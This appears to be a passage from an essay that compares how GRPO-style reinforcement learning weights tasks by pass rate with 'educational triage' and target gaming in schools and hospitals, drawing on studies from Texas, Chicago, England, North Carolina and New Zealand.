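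| Pass rate | Slope (Dr. GRPO's multiplier) | Extra weight in GRPO | GRPO's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 31.6 | 0.03 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. As the pass rate falls below one half, the extra weight grows, but the slope shrinks faster, so the update still gets smaller. A task with a pass rate of 0.05 gets 44 percent of the multiplier of a task at one half under GRPO and 19 percent under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore narrows the gap between borderline and far cases but doesn't close it. The extra weight is symmetric around one half, so a task at 0.95 gets the same extra weight as a task at 0.05.

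Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe the same result as a change of objective. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over all tasks, instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is the extra weight. Raising a pass rate from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the function by 0.044, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the function by only 0.020. Both objectives peak when the model solves every task every time, but they differ in which gains count most along the way.

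The gap between borderline and far cases is wider for pass rates than for parameters, because the slope affects both the size of a step and how much a step of a given size raises the pass rate. In the one-parameter task, a small step at p = 0.05 raises the pass rate 4 percent as much as one at p = 0.5 under Dr. GRPO, and 8 percent as much under GRPO.

Small groups reduce the difficulty bias. If a group of eight answers to a very hard task includes both right and wrong ones, it nearly always has just one right answer, which makes GRPO's multiplier about 3.0 times Dr. GRPO's. For a task with a pass rate of one half, GRPO's multiplier is on average about 2.1 times Dr. GRPO's. Compared with Dr. GRPO, GRPO therefore increases the weight of very hard tasks relative to borderline ones by a factor of at most about 1.4 with eight rollouts, while the factor would have no upper limit with unlimited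 rollouts.

In another sense, GRPO gives right answers to hard tasks too little weight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO underestimates the advantage of right answers to hard tasks because it learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and that dividing by σ doesn't correct the error. At a pass rate of 0.05, a right answer would have an advantage of 4.36 in a very large group, but at most 2.65 in a group of eight. Newer weighting rules, such as the one in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), are designed to amplify right answers to hard tasks.

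### How often a group is silent

All G rollouts are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

probability that a group is silent = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.5, the chance that all eight answers are right is 1/256, and so is the chance that all are wrong, so only one group in 128 gives no training signal. At a pass rate of 0.05, all eight answers are wrong 66 percent of the time, and the chance that all are right is negligible. At 0.001, 99.2 percent of groups give no signal. Only about one group in 125 contains a right answer, so even 300 groups sampled from this task would provide a signal only two or three times.

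A task far below the threshold can still improve because of these rare groups. When a group contains a right answer, GRPO's multiplier is 0.331, about two-thirds of the maximum. Averaged over all groups, however, the multiplier is only 0.0026 for the task with a success rate of 0.001, compared with 0.46 for a task with a success rate of one half.

Larger groups help, but the number of rollouts needed rises steeply as tasks get harder. To have an even chance of a mixed group, the program needs 14 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.05 and 693 at 0.001. If the pass rate is exactly 0 or 1, no number of rollouts is enough. Bay and Yearick also calculate that a group needs 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, and 69 at 0.05, for GRPO's average multiplier to reach 95 percent of its value in a very large group. Using one group size for all tasks therefore gives tasks with middling pass rates more rollouts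 than they need and tasks with extreme pass rates too few.

A developer who wants to avoid silent groups has to predict pass rates, but *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a prediction of one half may be an average over very easy and very hard tasks that the predictor can't tell apart. If half of the tasks have a pass rate of 0.001 and the other half 0.999, the average is one half, but 99.2 percent of groups of eight are silent.

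### Estimates from 215,608 mathematics problems

How much this matters in practice depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. Bay and Yearick took their figures from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from 2024. The model failed every attempt at 4.0 percent of the problems and succeeded on every attempt at 7.2 percent.

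Bay and Yearick apply the silent-group formula to these pass rates and estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight rollouts would be silent. The estimate falls to 32 percent for groups of 16 and 17 percent for groups of 64. To check the first estimate, they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts and found that 43 percent were silent.

They also conclude that 11.2 percent of the problems would give no training signal at any group size, because the model solved them either never or always. This treats the recorded pass rates as exact. If the true pass rate on a problem were 1 percent, the model would fail all 64 attempts about half the time, yet a larger group would sometimes include a right answer. The 11.2 percent is therefore better read as an upper estimate for this model. The share would also differ for a stronger model, which would solve more of the problems every time.

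Bay and Yearick used the same data to measure the size of the difficulty bias. They added up the multipliers for all the problems and calculated the share that went to problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. With very large groups, this share is 13.9 percent under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 percent under GRPO. The share for problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 falls from 22.8 percent under Dr. GRPO to 17.5 percent under GRPO.

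### A simulated training run

To study these weights over time, Bay and Yearick simulated 150 steps of training on 6,000 one-parameter tasks, using groups of eight and starting pass rates that followed the Big-Math distribution. The share of silent groups closely matched the formula throughout and rose toward 100 percent as the tasks became easy. The most extreme tasks received 14.3 percent of the update under Dr. GRPO and 17.0 percent under GRPO, a much smaller difference than with very large groups.

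The tasks that started in the hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. They improved fastest under DAPO, but this version of DAPO drew 3.5 times as many groups, and the extra draws went mostly to very easy and very hard tasks. The published method instead fills the batch with newly drawn tasks, so the simulation may overstate how much DAPO helps the hardest tasks.

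The gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is also hard to interpret. GRPO's multiplier is at least twice Dr. GRPO's for every mixed group, so with the same step size GRPO would be faster even without a bias toward hard tasks. Bay and Yearick don't mention adjusting for this in their description of the run.

The simulated tasks also follow the same equations as the theory, so the close match confirms the arithmetic but does not show that a language model would behave the same way. Each task has its own parameter, so training on one cannot affect performance on another. The simulation can therefore show that hard tasks improve slowly, but it cannot test whether training on borderline tasks makes the model worse at the others.

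### Reward variance and expected improvement

For a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call it the task's learnability and use it to bound how much the model can improve in one step. If the step is small and follows the slope of the pass rate, the improvement is roughly the step size times the squared length of the slope. They show that

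squared length of the slope ≤ F × p(1 − p)

where F is the average squared length of the gradients of the model's answers.

The proof assumes that, within an answer, the gradients of the pieces of text are unrelated to their advantages in a particular way. When the whole answer gets a single advantage, as in the leave-one-out method, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound without this assumption. But the bound favors borderline tasks only if F isn't much larger for very easy and very hard ones. Foster and colleagues checked this on two sets of mathematics problems and found almost no correlation between learnability and the size of the gradients.

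The bound is only an upper limit on how much a model can improve at a task in one step. A model can't improve much at a very easy or very hard task, but it may not improve much at a borderline task either. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin that someone has just flipped came up heads or tails. There is nothing for the model to learn, but the task is as learnable as possible by this measure because the model is right half the time.

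They also measured how closely learnability tracks the squared length of the slope in real models. For the leave-one-out method, the correlation was 0.15 on one set of problems and 0.43 on the other. For GRPO, it was 0.38 on the second set and 0.13 on the first, where it was not statistically significant. Borderline tasks tend to produce larger updates, but much of the variation in update size comes from other factors.

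Foster and colleagues also say that GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes p(1 − p) from the bound, leaving only F. This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's identity. In the one-parameter task, F is itself p(1 − p), so the bound allows an update of length √(p(1 − p)), the same length the identity gives for a large group. If F is about the same for every task in a real model, the bound would allow GRPO's updates to be as large for hard tasks as for borderline ones, provided the contrast between right and wrong answers was much stronger on the hard tasks.

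Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at p(1 − p) by a different route. They consider training that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The best model under this penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). They then measure how far the starting model is from this best one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Their result is

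distance from the starting model to the best model ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

This result from Bae and colleagues is about the distance between two models. It doesn't establish how much accuracy rises or how quickly training covers that distance, although they describe it as a lower bound on expected improvement and *Restoring the Sweet Spot* repeats the description.

The proof also assumes that β is large and drops the smaller terms, so the inequality is only approximate. With β = 2 and p = 0.5, the exact distance is 0.0309, slightly below the inequality's minimum of 0.0313. A weak penalty changes the pattern. With β = 0.1, the exact distance is 4.3 for a task at p = 0.5 and 6.7 for a task at p = 0.1, because the harder task has more room to improve. Dr. GRPO and DAPO drop the penalty. Foster and colleagues' bound therefore gives better theoretical support for training on borderline tasks, since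 it concerns the size of a step.

Both bounds also consider each task separately. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) use p(1 − p) to choose which tasks to repeat. They warn that if a model trains only on borderline tasks, it might forget how to solve tasks it had mastered, and hard tasks might never become learnable. To avoid this, they mix the repeated tasks with fresh ones from the whole collection.

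Continuing to draw easy tasks helps protect against forgetting. If the pass rate on one of them slips from 0.999 to 0.9, the share of its groups of eight attempts that produce no update falls from 99 percent to 43 percent. The updates then begin to push the pass rate back up, which can't happen if the program has stopped drawing the task.

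## What teachers and hospital staff did: case studies

Teachers and hospital staff, unlike an update formula, have reasons for helping one person before another, and researchers can watch them work and ask about those reasons. Researchers can't determine the reasons from test scores alone. If students near a cutoff gain the most, their teachers may have singled them out, but a new textbook aimed at average students could produce the same pattern.

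### A Texas elementary school

Booher-Jennings (2005), in *Below the bubble*, studied how an urban elementary school responded to the Texas Accountability System, which rated schools by how many of their students passed a state test. Joshua Benton's newspaper column *TAKS push not so equal* describes what Booher-Jennings saw there over several months. In the fall, teachers gave their students a sample test and used the results to divide them into three groups: "passers", "remedial" students, and bubble kids in between. The bubble kids were just short of the passing mark, which was generally 65 to 70 percent of the questions.

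The school then gave the bubble kids all the extra help it could, including sessions with the reading specialist, tutoring after school and on Saturdays, small-group work in class, and extra reading time with the librarians and the gym teacher. One teacher pointed to a third grader's score of 25 percent and said it would take two years to get her to pass, "so there's really no hope for her." Another said that a third grader at 22 wouldn't be close even after improving to 40, while one at 60 was "in shooting range."

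This reasoning is nearly the same as in Neal and Schanzenbach's model, except that the model treats a school as a single decision maker. A school might find a two-year effort worthwhile because the student would probably still be there to pass in fourth grade, but a third-grade teacher would do half the work and a colleague would get credit for the pass. Almost all the teachers complained to Booher-Jennings that colleagues in earlier grades had sent them badly prepared students.

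Some of the extra help came outside school hours, but one teacher also reported giving the bubble kids more attention in class. That took time from ordinary lessons, so the weakest students may have lost teaching as well as missing out on tutoring. Observing one school can't establish how much less they learned as a result. It is also unclear how much the bubble kids gained. Benton writes that they usually end up passing, but students who are a few points short in the fall have months of lessons ahead, and many might have passed without Saturday tutoring.

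Booher-Jennings argues that the rating only partly explains the teachers' behavior. In her account, the district and the wider school system also equated good teaching with high test scores, which changed how teachers saw their work and dealt with one another. Some teachers may have learned triage as a professional technique. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* quotes a 2006 article by Booher-Jennings in which a consultant tells teachers to color-code their students. Students who can pass with a little extra help are yellow, while hopeless cases and students who don't count are red. The consultant tells teachers to concentrate on the yellow group because "They'll give you the biggest return on your investment."

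Nobody can tell from one school how common this was. Benton, a reporter, had talked to dozens of Texas teachers who did some version of it, but they weren't a random sample. Education Next noted that press accounts of triage under No Child Left Behind relied almost entirely on anecdotes.

### English league tables and a Chicago after-school program

The term "educational triage" comes from *Rationing Education* (2000), by David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell. According to Thompson (2020), who writes about sociology for students, they studied English secondary schools in the late 1990s through observation, interviews with teachers and the schools' own documents. At the time, the main league table compared schools by the share of students with at least five A* to C grades in GCSEs, the exams that English students take at about 16.

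Under this rule, the most useful student to help was one heading for four Cs and several Ds, because turning one D into a C added a student to the count, while another C for a student who already had eight added nothing. Gillborn and Youdell wrote of a "D-to-C conversion" and an "A-to-C economy," in which the five-pass figure drove decisions about what students studied, which groups they joined and how much support they got. One headteacher called exam preparation the school's "supreme and unavoidable constraint." The sorting was much like that in Texas. As Tutor2u's study guide *Educational Triage* summarizes it, schools separated the students who would succeed anyway and the hopeless cases from the borderline students who needed help to get five passes.

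In Neal and Schanzenbach's model, the school knows each student's ability. But Gillborn and Youdell report in *Tes*, a magazine for teachers, that English schools disproportionately judged working-class and Black students to lack the "ability" or the "attitude" to succeed. A student whom teachers wrongly write off loses help that would have been worthwhile even by the school's own measure. If that student then fails, the teachers will seem to have been right. Gillborn and Youdell suggested suspending the league tables for a year or two while officials looked for a better measure, and monitoring the ethnicity of the students who were missing out.

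White and Rosenbaum (2007) studied a Chicago school serving disadvantaged students after the district introduced its own accountability system in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach report that the school set up an after-school program aimed at students near important cutoff scores. They regard this study and the Texas one as clear evidence that staff deliberately moved resources away from low performers.

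Such a program reaches different students depending on the cutoff, and Chicago had two kinds. The district judged schools by how many students scored above national norms. It also used much lower scores to decide which third, sixth and eighth graders had to attend summer school and perhaps repeat the year. Tutoring students near the lower cutoffs would reach children whom schools had little reason to help if they were judged only by the national norms.

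### Students whose scores did not count

A school can also raise its pass rate by removing failing students from the count. If 60 of its 100 students pass, getting one more through raises the rate to 61 percent, while removing five who fail raises it to 63.2 percent. The school gains most by removing students far below the passing mark, since a borderline student might still pass.

Benton's *Is TAKS approach fair?* reports that teachers at the Texas school spoke of "accountables" and "unaccountables." The unaccountables were mainly students who had changed schools after the last Friday in October and some of those in special education. One teacher required all her accountable students to attend tutoring three days a week and said her ten unaccountable students were "put on the back burner." At a planning meeting, a teacher asked whether she needed to worry about a student who wasn't accountable,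 and a colleague told her not to. Unaccountable students did not affect the school's rating however close they were to the passing mark, whether a late arrival was at 64 percent or 20.

The October date excluded students automatically, but staff had some control over who was in special education. Booher-Jennings found that when students threatened the school's rating, teachers tried to exclude them by referring them for special education. The motive matters because a child with an undiagnosed learning disability may benefit from a referral. Enrollment records would show more students in special education whatever the motive, so researchers can only learn that staff were thinking about the rating by talking to them or watching them.

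Exclusions had large effects on ratings. In a later study of Houston, Booher-Jennings and Andrew Beveridge estimated how schools would have been rated if every student had taken the test and every score had counted. Benton reports that 37.7 percent of the city's schools would have dropped to a lower rating because of their reading scores, and nearly 28 percent because of mathematics. These figures measure the effect of all exclusions, including those that schools didn't cause. In 2005, one Dallas elementary school excluded 20 percent of its students for enrolling late, and another excluded 30.8 percent of its Black students. Frequent moves by families could account for much of that. Texas later asked the federal government to let it leave out students who hadn't been in the same district for two years in a row, but the government refused. The change would have removed another 10 percent of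 students from the count.

### Emergency departments as the limit approaches

Staff in one NHS emergency department focused on patients nearing the four-hour limit. Vezyridis and Timmons (2014), in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, interviewed 28 staff in 2008 at one of the largest hospitals in the UK. The department's computer system listed every patient, with a central column that turned green, amber or red according to how close each patient was to the limit. Staff described "a very strict plan of action" for patients nearing it. The nurse in charge called the bed manager to find a place on a ward. Nurses would also "ring and harass" or "badger" specialist doctors until they came, and if a doctor didn't come, the department recorded that as the reason for missing the target. The department also held a weekly meeting to review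 the patients who had stayed too long.

For *Zero to Hero*, Kirk, Cohen and colleagues (2023) spent 200 hours observing emergency departments at two English hospitals and interviewed 35 staff. They describe a boy in the children's area who was approaching the four-hour limit and couldn't leave until a specialist had looked at his X-rays. A nurse tried to arrange a bed in case he needed one, but the ward's nurses wouldn't take his details before the specialist had decided. She telephoned more and more senior people while looking after other patients. The specialist arrived with a few minutes to spare, and the boy went to a ward. The nurse said afterward that she had to "bite her tongue," and that most ward staff didn't understand the priority she gave to the limit.

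The boy probably waited less than he would have without a target, since the nurse's calls were meant to speed up a decision he needed anyway. But the target can also work against a patient's interests. A clinician told Vezyridis and Timmons that the nurses in charge came under a lot of pressure to move even unstable patients who needed to stay.

Staff didn't want to go back to the old system, though. They remembered patients who had waited two days for a bed on a ward. Before the target, patients with minor injuries kept being moved to the back of the queue. Afterward they had a separate queue, often with specially trained nurses who could treat them without a doctor. So the hospital's response helped patients with easy problems too, whereas the Texas school had little extra to offer students who were sure to pass. Emergency staff in another interview study, *Empathy and Efficiency in Healthcare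 at Times of Austerity*, also credited the target with ending long waits.

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Vezyridis and Timmons describe what staff did for patients who had already passed four hours. Although further delay didn't affect the target, staff may still have hurried for the patients' sake.

Vezyridis and Timmons found no evidence that the type or quality of care had changed, though some nurses worried that they had less time to talk to patients. Interviews are a weak test of whether care changed, and of the 28 people interviewed, 23 were nurses and none were doctors.

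### Stopping the clock and changing the count

Hospitals, like schools, can change which patients count. Reviewing earlier research, *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) notes that some hospitals in England kept arriving patients in ambulances so that the clock started later, and some recorded patients as having left the department while they were still there. A hospital can also open a clinical decision unit, a ward attached to the emergency department where doctors have more time to decide about complicated patients. *Operational research as implementation science* points out that a patient nearing the four-hour limit can no longer miss the target once moved to such a unit. The patient may be better off in a proper bed, but after the move the target no longer gives staff a reason to hurry.

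Tenbensel and colleagues studied these practices in four New Zealand hospitals, where from 2009 the government wanted 95 percent of patients to leave the emergency department within six hours. In 68 interviews from 2011 and 2012, staff at all four hospitals brought up manipulation without being asked about it. At one, nurses scanned patients out of the department before the six-hour mark while the patients were still waiting to go up to a ward, which one interviewee found "quite unsafe." Because the accounts were unprompted, they are good evidence that manipulation occurred at each hospital, but the number of people who mentioned it is a poor guide to how often it happened.

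Other patients were moved whether or not they were ready. At the first hospital, no surgical registrars worked overnight, so a surgical patient who arrived at 10 p.m. would stay in the emergency department until nearly 4 a.m. and then go to an assessment unit, which stopped the clock.

The fourth hospital instead increased the total by counting patients who went straight to its short-stay unit on a family doctor's referral, although emergency staff never cared for them. By 2012, 24 percent of its recorded emergency patients had stayed for less than 15 minutes, including a few whom the hospital had sent elsewhere. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 recorded patients stay for less than 15 minutes and 50 others stay longer than six hours. The hospital then meets its 95 percent target exactly, but only 93.4 percent of the other 760 patients leave within six hours.

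Tenbensel and colleagues found more manipulation in hospitals that were closer to the target, as one would expect if managers cared about reaching 95 percent. But the two hospitals that started furthest behind also had less short-stay space until new facilities opened in 2011, so they had fewer places to move patients. At the third hospital, which never reached the target in these years, managers put less pressure on staff and some clinicians refused to cooperate. One objected to taking patients off the screen early because "we need to know who is here."

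Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the highest levels of manipulation more to senior managers' strategies than to the motives of nurses and doctors. At the first hospital, a new chief executive directly pressured emergency staff, who had few spare beds and resorted to placing patients in ward corridors. At the fourth, managers decided to count the referred patients. The researchers also report that the target brought real improvements in how patients moved through the hospital, mostly in the first 18 months, before the manipulation intensified.

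## Who gained when schools were judged on pass counts: test-score studies

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for testing specialists, lists triage among the unintended consequences of judging schools by test scores, along with cheating and a narrower curriculum. The case studies leave little doubt that some schools practice triage, but they can't establish how much the students learned.

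Researchers who have analyzed the test scores of millions of American students disagree about who gained when schools were judged on pass counts. In Chicago, students in the middle gained the most and the weakest gained nothing, but in several other places the weakest students gained as much as anyone or more.

### Chicago before and after two reforms

Neal and Schanzenbach tested their model on fifth graders in Chicago's public schools, where the district introduced its own pass count in 1996 and No Child Left Behind took effect in 2002. For each reform, they compared students who took a test soon after it began to count with students who took it shortly before. All these students had also taken a similar test in third grade, when it had no serious consequences for their school.

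Neal and Schanzenbach used fifth graders from before the reform to estimate the fifth-grade score to expect from a student with a given third-grade result. They then predicted how the later students would have scored under the old rules and subtracted these predictions from the actual scores. They did this separately for each tenth of students, ranked by third-grade score.

Students in the bottom two tenths did not gain in reading or mathematics. The largest gains were in the sixth tenth, at about 0.1 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in mathematics. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 54 percent of it. The evidence for the top tenth was mixed.

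Much the same pattern appeared after both reforms, so a single coincidence, such as a new textbook in 2002, can't easily explain it. But Neal and Schanzenbach had no comparable scores from other Illinois districts, so they couldn't rule out that other changes in Chicago around the time of each reform contributed.

The results support the claims that students in the middle gained the most and that the weakest students gained nothing. The evidence that the reforms harmed the weakest students is less strong. In the 2007 working paper, the weakest fifth graders scored about the same as predicted or lower, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude only that the reforms may have harmed them. These students were mostly Black and Hispanic. But average scores in Chicago rose, and the district had few white students, so the law could have narrowed the gap between white and minority students across Illinois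 while doing nothing for a large group of minority students in Chicago.

After the 1996 reform, sixth and eighth graders also faced the district's much lower cutoff for summer school. Sixth graders tended to gain more than fifth graders in every tenth. Even the weakest sixth and eighth graders scored no lower than predicted, though students in the middle still gained the most.

This is what the model predicts if a lower cutoff makes weak students worth helping. But the lower cutoff also gave students a strong reason to work, since few children want to spend the summer in school. The scores can't separate the students' effort from their teachers'.

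### Texas, Washington State and England

Most other researchers had no record of how much students gained before their schools came under pressure, so they compared students whose passes mattered a lot to their school with students whose passes mattered less.

Reback (2008), in *Teaching to the Rating*, used Texas data from the 1990s to study which students gained when schools were judged on pass rates. Students made more progress when their gains were likely to add the most to the school's pass rate. To measure progress, as Ladd and Lauen (2009) explain in *Status versus Growth*, Reback compared each student's score with the average for students in the same grade who had the same score a year earlier, then adjusted the difference for how widely those students' scores varied.

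But when a school had a realistic chance of a better rating, its lowest performers also did better than expected, even if they had no chance of passing. *Madame Secretary Demands Triage, Randy Reback Delivers* (Eduwonkette, 2008) summarizes the findings for mathematics: schools directed resources to particular students, which somewhat hurt those students' reading, and also made broad changes that helped very low achievers.

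Reback's study therefore supports the claim that borderline students gain more and contradicts the claim that students far below the cutoff gain nothing. Neal and Schanzenbach call the study consistent with their results, while *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2012) lists it among those that found no triage favoring students in the middle.

Krieg found slower growth at both ends of the ability range in Washington State under No Child Left Behind, a result closer to those from Chicago.

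In England, Burgess and colleagues (2005) studied secondary schools under league tables that counted students with five good grades. Less able students gained less at schools where many students were close to the threshold. This is consistent with teaching time being scarce, so that more borderline students leave less of it for less able students. However, schools with many borderline students may differ in other ways, such as their teachers or courses, and there were no scores from before the league tables for comparison.

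### Where the weakest students gained

In Education Next, Matthew Springer looked for triage among 300,000 students in a western state between 2002 and 2005 and found none. The state tested students every fall and spring, and schools received a forecast of each student's spring result within days of the fall test. Teachers therefore knew which students were near the cutoff, much as teachers in Texas did.

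Springer ranked students by their fall mathematics scores, divided them into 20 equal groups, and compared each student's gain by spring with the gains of others in the same group. In schools that had missed the federal target the year before, the weakest students gained about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly twice as much as students just short of the cutoff. Students above the cutoff did not lose ground.

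The state was mostly white and rural, with small schools, and 53 to 90 percent of its students were proficient in mathematics, depending on the grade and year. The sociologist Jennifer Jennings, writing as Eduwonkette (2007), replied that we shouldn't expect triage where schools have plenty of resources or where few students fail. Schools with the most disadvantaged students, the law's main focus, are less likely to meet either condition.

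A larger study, Ballou and Springer's *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (2017), also did not find that schools neglected their weakest students. Ballou and Springer compared students in grades that counted toward a school's target with students in grades that did not yet count, as the federal law was phased in between 2002–03 and 2005–06. In an earlier version covering seven states, they found gains for students at the bottom and no consistent evidence that schools under pressure neglected their strongest students.

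Ladd and Lauen studied North Carolina, where schools were judged in two ways. Since 1996–97, the state had paid teachers a bonus of up to $1,500 if their school's students improved more than expected, whatever their starting scores. From 2002–03, schools also had to meet the federal target for the share of students at grade level, so a school could meet one standard and miss the other.

Ladd and Lauen used 4.7 million yearly records for students in grades 3 to 8. They compared students' results in the year after their school missed a target with the same students' results in other years. They measured all effects relative to students who scored just above grade level. Schools have reason to protect those students, who could easily slip below the cutoff, so triage would appear as negative effects at both ends of the score range.

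In schools that had missed only the federal target, students below grade level gained relative to this group in both subjects, more in mathematics than in reading, and even those at the bottom did not fall behind. Students well above grade level lost ground, mainly in reading. Ladd and Lauen point out that if every student's score matters equally, the net effect on the distribution of reading scores was clearly negative, since about four-fifths of students were above grade level.

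The strongest students fared differently in schools that had missed only the state's growth target, which has no cutoff for individual students. In mathematics, they gained about 0.04 standard deviations relative to students just above grade level, and the weakest students gained about 0.06. In reading, the strongest students gained and those below grade level neither gained nor lost.

Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states where the federal law introduced school accountability with states that already had it, where the law changed less. They measured achievement with a national test that has no consequences for schools. By 2007, the law had raised fourth graders' average mathematics score by about 0.23 standard deviations, with gains near both the bottom and the top of the score distribution. The study found no improvement in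 fourth-grade reading.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. Springer, like Ladd and Lauen, compares schools that had missed a target with schools that had met it, but the same law applied to both. If every school in the state gave less attention to its weakest students, this comparison would not reveal it. Ladd and Lauen acknowledge that the accountability system could have raised or lowered scores in both groups.

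The Chicago comparison avoids this problem because it uses students from before each reform. Dee and Jacob's comparison largely avoids it too, but they still found gains at the bottom, so the choice of comparison can't be the whole explanation.

### What happened when North Carolina raised the cutoff

Ladd and Lauen suggest another explanation, which is that North Carolina's standard was low. Lauen and Gaddis illustrate this with two imaginary states. In one, the cutoff is at the 5th percentile, so almost nobody is far below it and schools have few students to give up on. In the other, the cutoff is at the 65th percentile, and many students are unlikely to reach it.

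North Carolina later provided a test of this when it raised its standard for mathematics in 2006 and for reading in 2008. The share of students at grade level fell from 89 to 64 percent in mathematics and from 88 to 59 percent in reading.

Lauen and Gaddis used about 1.9 million yearly records in each subject. They estimated the difference in student performance between schools that had just missed the federal target and schools that had met it, then calculated how that difference changed after the standard rose. To limit the influence of permanent differences between schools, they compared successive groups of students in the same school.

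The table shows the change for each group of students in standard deviations. The figures for the low and high groups combine two of their estimates.

| Earlier score | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 below grade level | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Near grade level | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| At least 0.5 above grade level | +0.11 | 0.00 |

In mathematics, students near grade level gained the most, as the economic model predicts. In reading, they clearly gained more than the strongest students, but the difference between their gains and those of the weakest students was too small to distinguish from chance.

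Lauen and Gaddis conclude that raising standards can promote triage, especially in mathematics. Their figures support the claim that gains are largest near the cutoff, but they don't show that the weakest students gained nothing or did worse. In mathematics, those students improved relative to similar students in schools that had met the target, though by less than students near grade level did. In the published version, Lauen and Gaddis (2016) add that the adverse effects on low achievers were largest in the lowest-achieving schools, where Jennings expected triage because there are more failing students to help and less time for each.

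An important weakness of the study is that North Carolina changed the scale of each test in the same year it raised the standard. Lauen and Gaddis express scores relative to the state average for each year, which makes the old and new tests easier to compare, but scores may still have reflected different skills after the change. This difference would affect their results only if it mattered more in the schools that had missed the target.

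### Lucky scores and uneven scales

Researchers who sort students by an earlier score have to deal with regression to the mean. Some students get a very low score because they had a bad day, and the next year they score closer to the average without having learned anything extra. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, a student who scores 2 standard deviations below average would be expected to score only 1.6 below the next time. This apparent gain of 0.4 standard deviations is about four times the largest reading gain in Chicago.

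The same effect makes the strongest students appear to fall back. A researcher who ignored it could therefore conclude that schools were helping their weakest students at the expense of the strongest when nothing had changed. Ladd and Lauen found nearly this pattern, so they repeated their analysis with Reback's measure, which compares students who had the same earlier score. The weakest students still showed no losses, while the losses among the strongest remained in reading but were less consistent in mathematics.

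Springer's 20 groups serve the same purpose, and Neal and Schanzenbach compare students with the same third-grade results, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

An uneven test scale is harder to rule out. A test with many questions of medium difficulty and few easy ones measures progress better among average students than among weak ones. If a weak student learns to add fractions but the test covers only harder topics, the student's score won't rise. In Chicago, this could have made gains look larger among average students even if all students had improved equally.

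If the largest gains move when the cutoff does, a flaw in the test's scale is a less likely explanation, because such a flaw stays in the same place unless the test changes. In North Carolina, the advantage of students near grade level grew when the standard rose, though the test changed too. In Chicago, older students faced a lower cutoff and the lowest scorers among them had better results, but the students also had their own reasons to work harder. Both results are in the direction expected from the model, and the two comparisons have different flaws.

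### Schools that cannot reach their target

A school has less reason to practice triage if it expects to miss its target whatever it does. Between 2004 and 2007, 64 percent of the North Carolina schools that missed the federal target in one year missed it again the next. Some may have seen no point in changing anything. Ladd and Lauen's estimates of the effect of federal pressure average over all schools that had missed the target, including any that had given up and those that were just short of it.

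Reback found that the weakest students gained when their school could realistically improve its rating. *Under Pressure* (Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, 2014) compared schools nationwide by how close they were to the federal target. Students at schools near the target scored up to 0.07 standard deviations higher in reading and science on tests that did not count toward it.

These studies suggest that schools work harder when a target is within reach, and that some of this effort helps students who are far from passing. That can't happen in Neal and Schanzenbach's model, because the school helps each student separately. But teachers spend most of their time with a whole class. If a school under pressure replaces a weak mathematics course with a better one, a student scoring 30 benefits as well as a student scoring 58.

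Reback, like Ladd and Lauen, suggests that results in mathematics and reading differ because schools try to improve them in different ways. Schools may improve mathematics by teaching the basics better to everyone, but try to improve reading by taking weak readers out for individual or small-group help. That help uses up teaching time, which could explain why stronger readers lost ground in both states. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but neither study included observations of how the schools taught.

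### Two tests in Houston

Most of the evidence so far comes from the tests that determined schools' ratings. Jennings and Sohn (2014), in *Measure for Measure*, used data from a large urban school district to compare such a test with one that did not count toward ratings. Kurtz (2014), in *Analysis of NCLB Could Be Crystal Ball for Common Core*, identifies the district as Houston and describes the results in detail.

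The study followed about 17,000 middle-school students between 2001 and 2004. Half were in sixth grade just before No Child Left Behind and half in the year it became law. They took both the Texas state test and the Stanford Achievement Test, but only the state test counted under the federal law. Texas had set a harder cutoff in mathematics than in reading, so students just short of passing in mathematics were relatively strong in that subject, while those just short of passing in reading were relatively weak in it.

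| | Mathematics (harder cutoff) | Reading (easier cutoff) |
|---|---|---|
| State test | Higher achievers gained and lower achievers lost ground | Lower achievers gained and higher achievers lost ground |
| Stanford test | Everyone gained | Everyone lost ground |

On the state test, the gains went to stronger students where the cutoff was high and to weaker students where it was low. This reversal is hard to explain by anything that favors strong or weak students in general, and it supports the idea that which students gain depends on how difficult the standard is.

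On the Stanford test, the gap between higher and lower achievers did not change in either subject. Jennings and Sohn conclude that teachers gave students near the cutoff more practice with the topics and question formats that reliably appeared on the state test. They call this instructional triage. A student who has learned to recognize the state test's usual kinds of questions will do better on it without necessarily knowing more mathematics.

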